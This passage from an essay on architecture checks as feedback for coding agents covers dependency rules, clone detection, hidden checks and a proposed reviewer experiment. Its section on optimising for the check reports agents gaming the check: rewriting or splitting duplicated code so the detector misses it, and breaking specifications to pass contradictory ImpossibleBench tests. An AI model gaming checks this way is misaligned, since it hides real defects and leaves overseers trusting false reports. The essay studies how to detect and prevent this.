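A check can also run while the agent works, so that the agent corrects a violation before anyone reviews the code. Böckeler used dependency-cruiser to enforce layers in the dashboard. One rule forbids the code that contacts outside services from importing the code that coordinates them. The error message names the broken rule and explains how all the layers are arranged. The agent broke the rules a handful of times and corrected itself each time. This account of one project is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the effect of the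 messages because there was no comparison with an agent that lacked them.

*Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends a slower version for code that a team has already merged. Tools such as ArchUnit find breaches of exact rules, while language models look for problems that depend on meaning and help to fix them. Thoughtworks warns that the first scan can find so many violations that a team has to decide which to fix first, and it advises keeping each fix small and checking that it improves the system. It places the technique in its "Assess" category, for ideas worth exploring, and gives no figures on how well it works.

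The measured effects of feedback come from narrower experiments. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, telling agents the exact locations of rule violations helped them make repairs. Chapados and colleagues found that feedback on complexity lowered erosion scores. Neither result shows that feedback about duplicates would reduce violations of other requirements.

In the base-rate example, one advantage of feedback over review is that a false alarm takes up some of an agent's computing time instead of ten minutes of a person's. But an agent may act on a false alarm, for example by merging the retry functions that the library's two services keep separate on purpose. Böckeler similarly worries that too much feedback could lead an agent to over-engineer the code. The message should therefore let the agent leave a clone in place and give a reason.

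### When agents optimise for the check

A measure often becomes less informative once people or agents work to improve it (Goodhart's law). An agent that has to reduce the number of clones can remove the duplicates, but it can also rewrite each copy until the detector no longer matches it, or split a long copied block into pieces below the detector's minimum length. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If the agent tries several versions and stops at the first one that passes, that version will sometimes lower the clone count without removing the duplication.

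In the base-rate example, suppose agents receive the check's results and respond to all 12 real flags. They remove six of the violations and rewrite the other six so that the check no longer finds them. The feedback reduces the total from 20 to 14, but the check now flags none of the remaining violations, so anyone who looked only at its results would think the agents had stopped breaking the rules.

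ImpossibleBench offers some evidence that feedback has this effect. Letting agents submit several times, with a report on the failed tests after each attempt, raised their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. The share of contradictory tasks that they passed by breaking the specification also rose, from 33% to 38%. Böckeler saw a similar trade-off without any cheating. Limits on the length of files and functions led the agent to write smaller components, but these had to pass long lists of values to one another.

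One response is to hide some checks from the agent. The library's agent might see the import test results and clone reports, while only the reviewers see the results of an embedding search and a language model's assessment of the closest matches. If clone reports become rarer but the hidden search still finds as many duplicates, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the visible check without reusing more code.

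When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, agents almost never passed an impossible task. Hiding them also reduced performance on the original tasks, presumably because the tests contained useful information about what the code should do. A team can avoid much of this loss by telling the agent the requirement and hiding only the check. For example, the library can state that all fees must come from `overdue_fee` without revealing how it searches for other fee functions.

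Roughly speaking, FrontierCode gives agents a task and the project's guidelines, but not the tests or the maintainers' full criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run also scores zero if the graders find that the agent consulted sources containing the solution.

A hidden check can still gradually become a target. If a team tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best hidden score, it is optimising for that score even though no agent has seen it. The hidden check may also miss the same violations as the visible one. A team therefore needs to inspect a random sample of unflagged changes. When violations are rare, finding one can take many inspections. In the original example, a reviewer who inspected 100 of the 890 unflagged changes would have almost a 40% chance of finding none of the eight violations among them.

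### An experiment to test the symptom argument

To test whether erosion is a symptom of other violations, researchers would first need to let both arise naturally, because if they wrote the clones and violations themselves, any correlation would reflect their own choices. They could take several real projects and give each some requirements that its tests don't cover and that are unrelated to duplication or imports. A library's lending system, for example, might require that borrowers' addresses never appear in a log file. Agents would then complete each task in these projects many times.

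Experts who had not seen the clone and dependency reports would decide which solutions broke a requirement. The researchers would match each of these solutions with one that broke no requirement, written by the same model for the same task and with a similar number of changed lines. If clones or forbidden imports were more common in the solutions with violations, neither the task nor the size of the change could explain the difference.

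Suppose 20% of the solutions with violations contained a new clone, compared with 10% of those without. A study would need roughly 200 solutions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If agents broke a requirement in 2% of attempts, finding 200 violations would take about 10,000 attempts. With tasks that encouraged violations, so that agents broke a requirement in 40% of attempts, about 500 would be enough, though the results might apply less well to ordinary work.

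A second stage would test whether the signal helps reviewers. The researchers could now plant extra violations, with a clean version of each change for comparison, as long as the reports were as accurate as in the first stage. They would randomly assign reviewers to one of three groups:

1. Reviewers who see only the diff and the test results.
2. Reviewers who also see the real clone and dependency reports.
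3. Reviewers who see sham reports, which flag the same number of changes but choose them at random from changes of similar size.

The sham reports are necessary because any warning might make a reviewer read more carefully. No reviewer should see both versions of the same change. The main outcomes would be the number of violations found per hour and the share of clean changes that reviewers wrongly reject.

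Most of the changes should be clean, as they would be in practice. If half of them contained a violation, 86% of the example check's flags would be real, and reviewers would learn to trust it. At the 2% rate, only 11% would be real, and reviewers might start to ignore them after a few dozen false alarms. Too many violations in the experiment could make the signal look much more useful than it is.

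METR's 2026 study is a good model for parts of this design because it used real maintainers and did not tell them who had written the code. But the maintainers gave an overall verdict on each patch, and rejected almost a third of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. Asking at least two reviewers about each written requirement would make the results depend less on taste.

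If reviewers with the real reports found more logged addresses than those with sham reports, that would directly support the symptom argument. If they found more duplicate functions but no more logged addresses, the reports would still help a team enforce its rules on reuse, but the team would need other checks for privacy.
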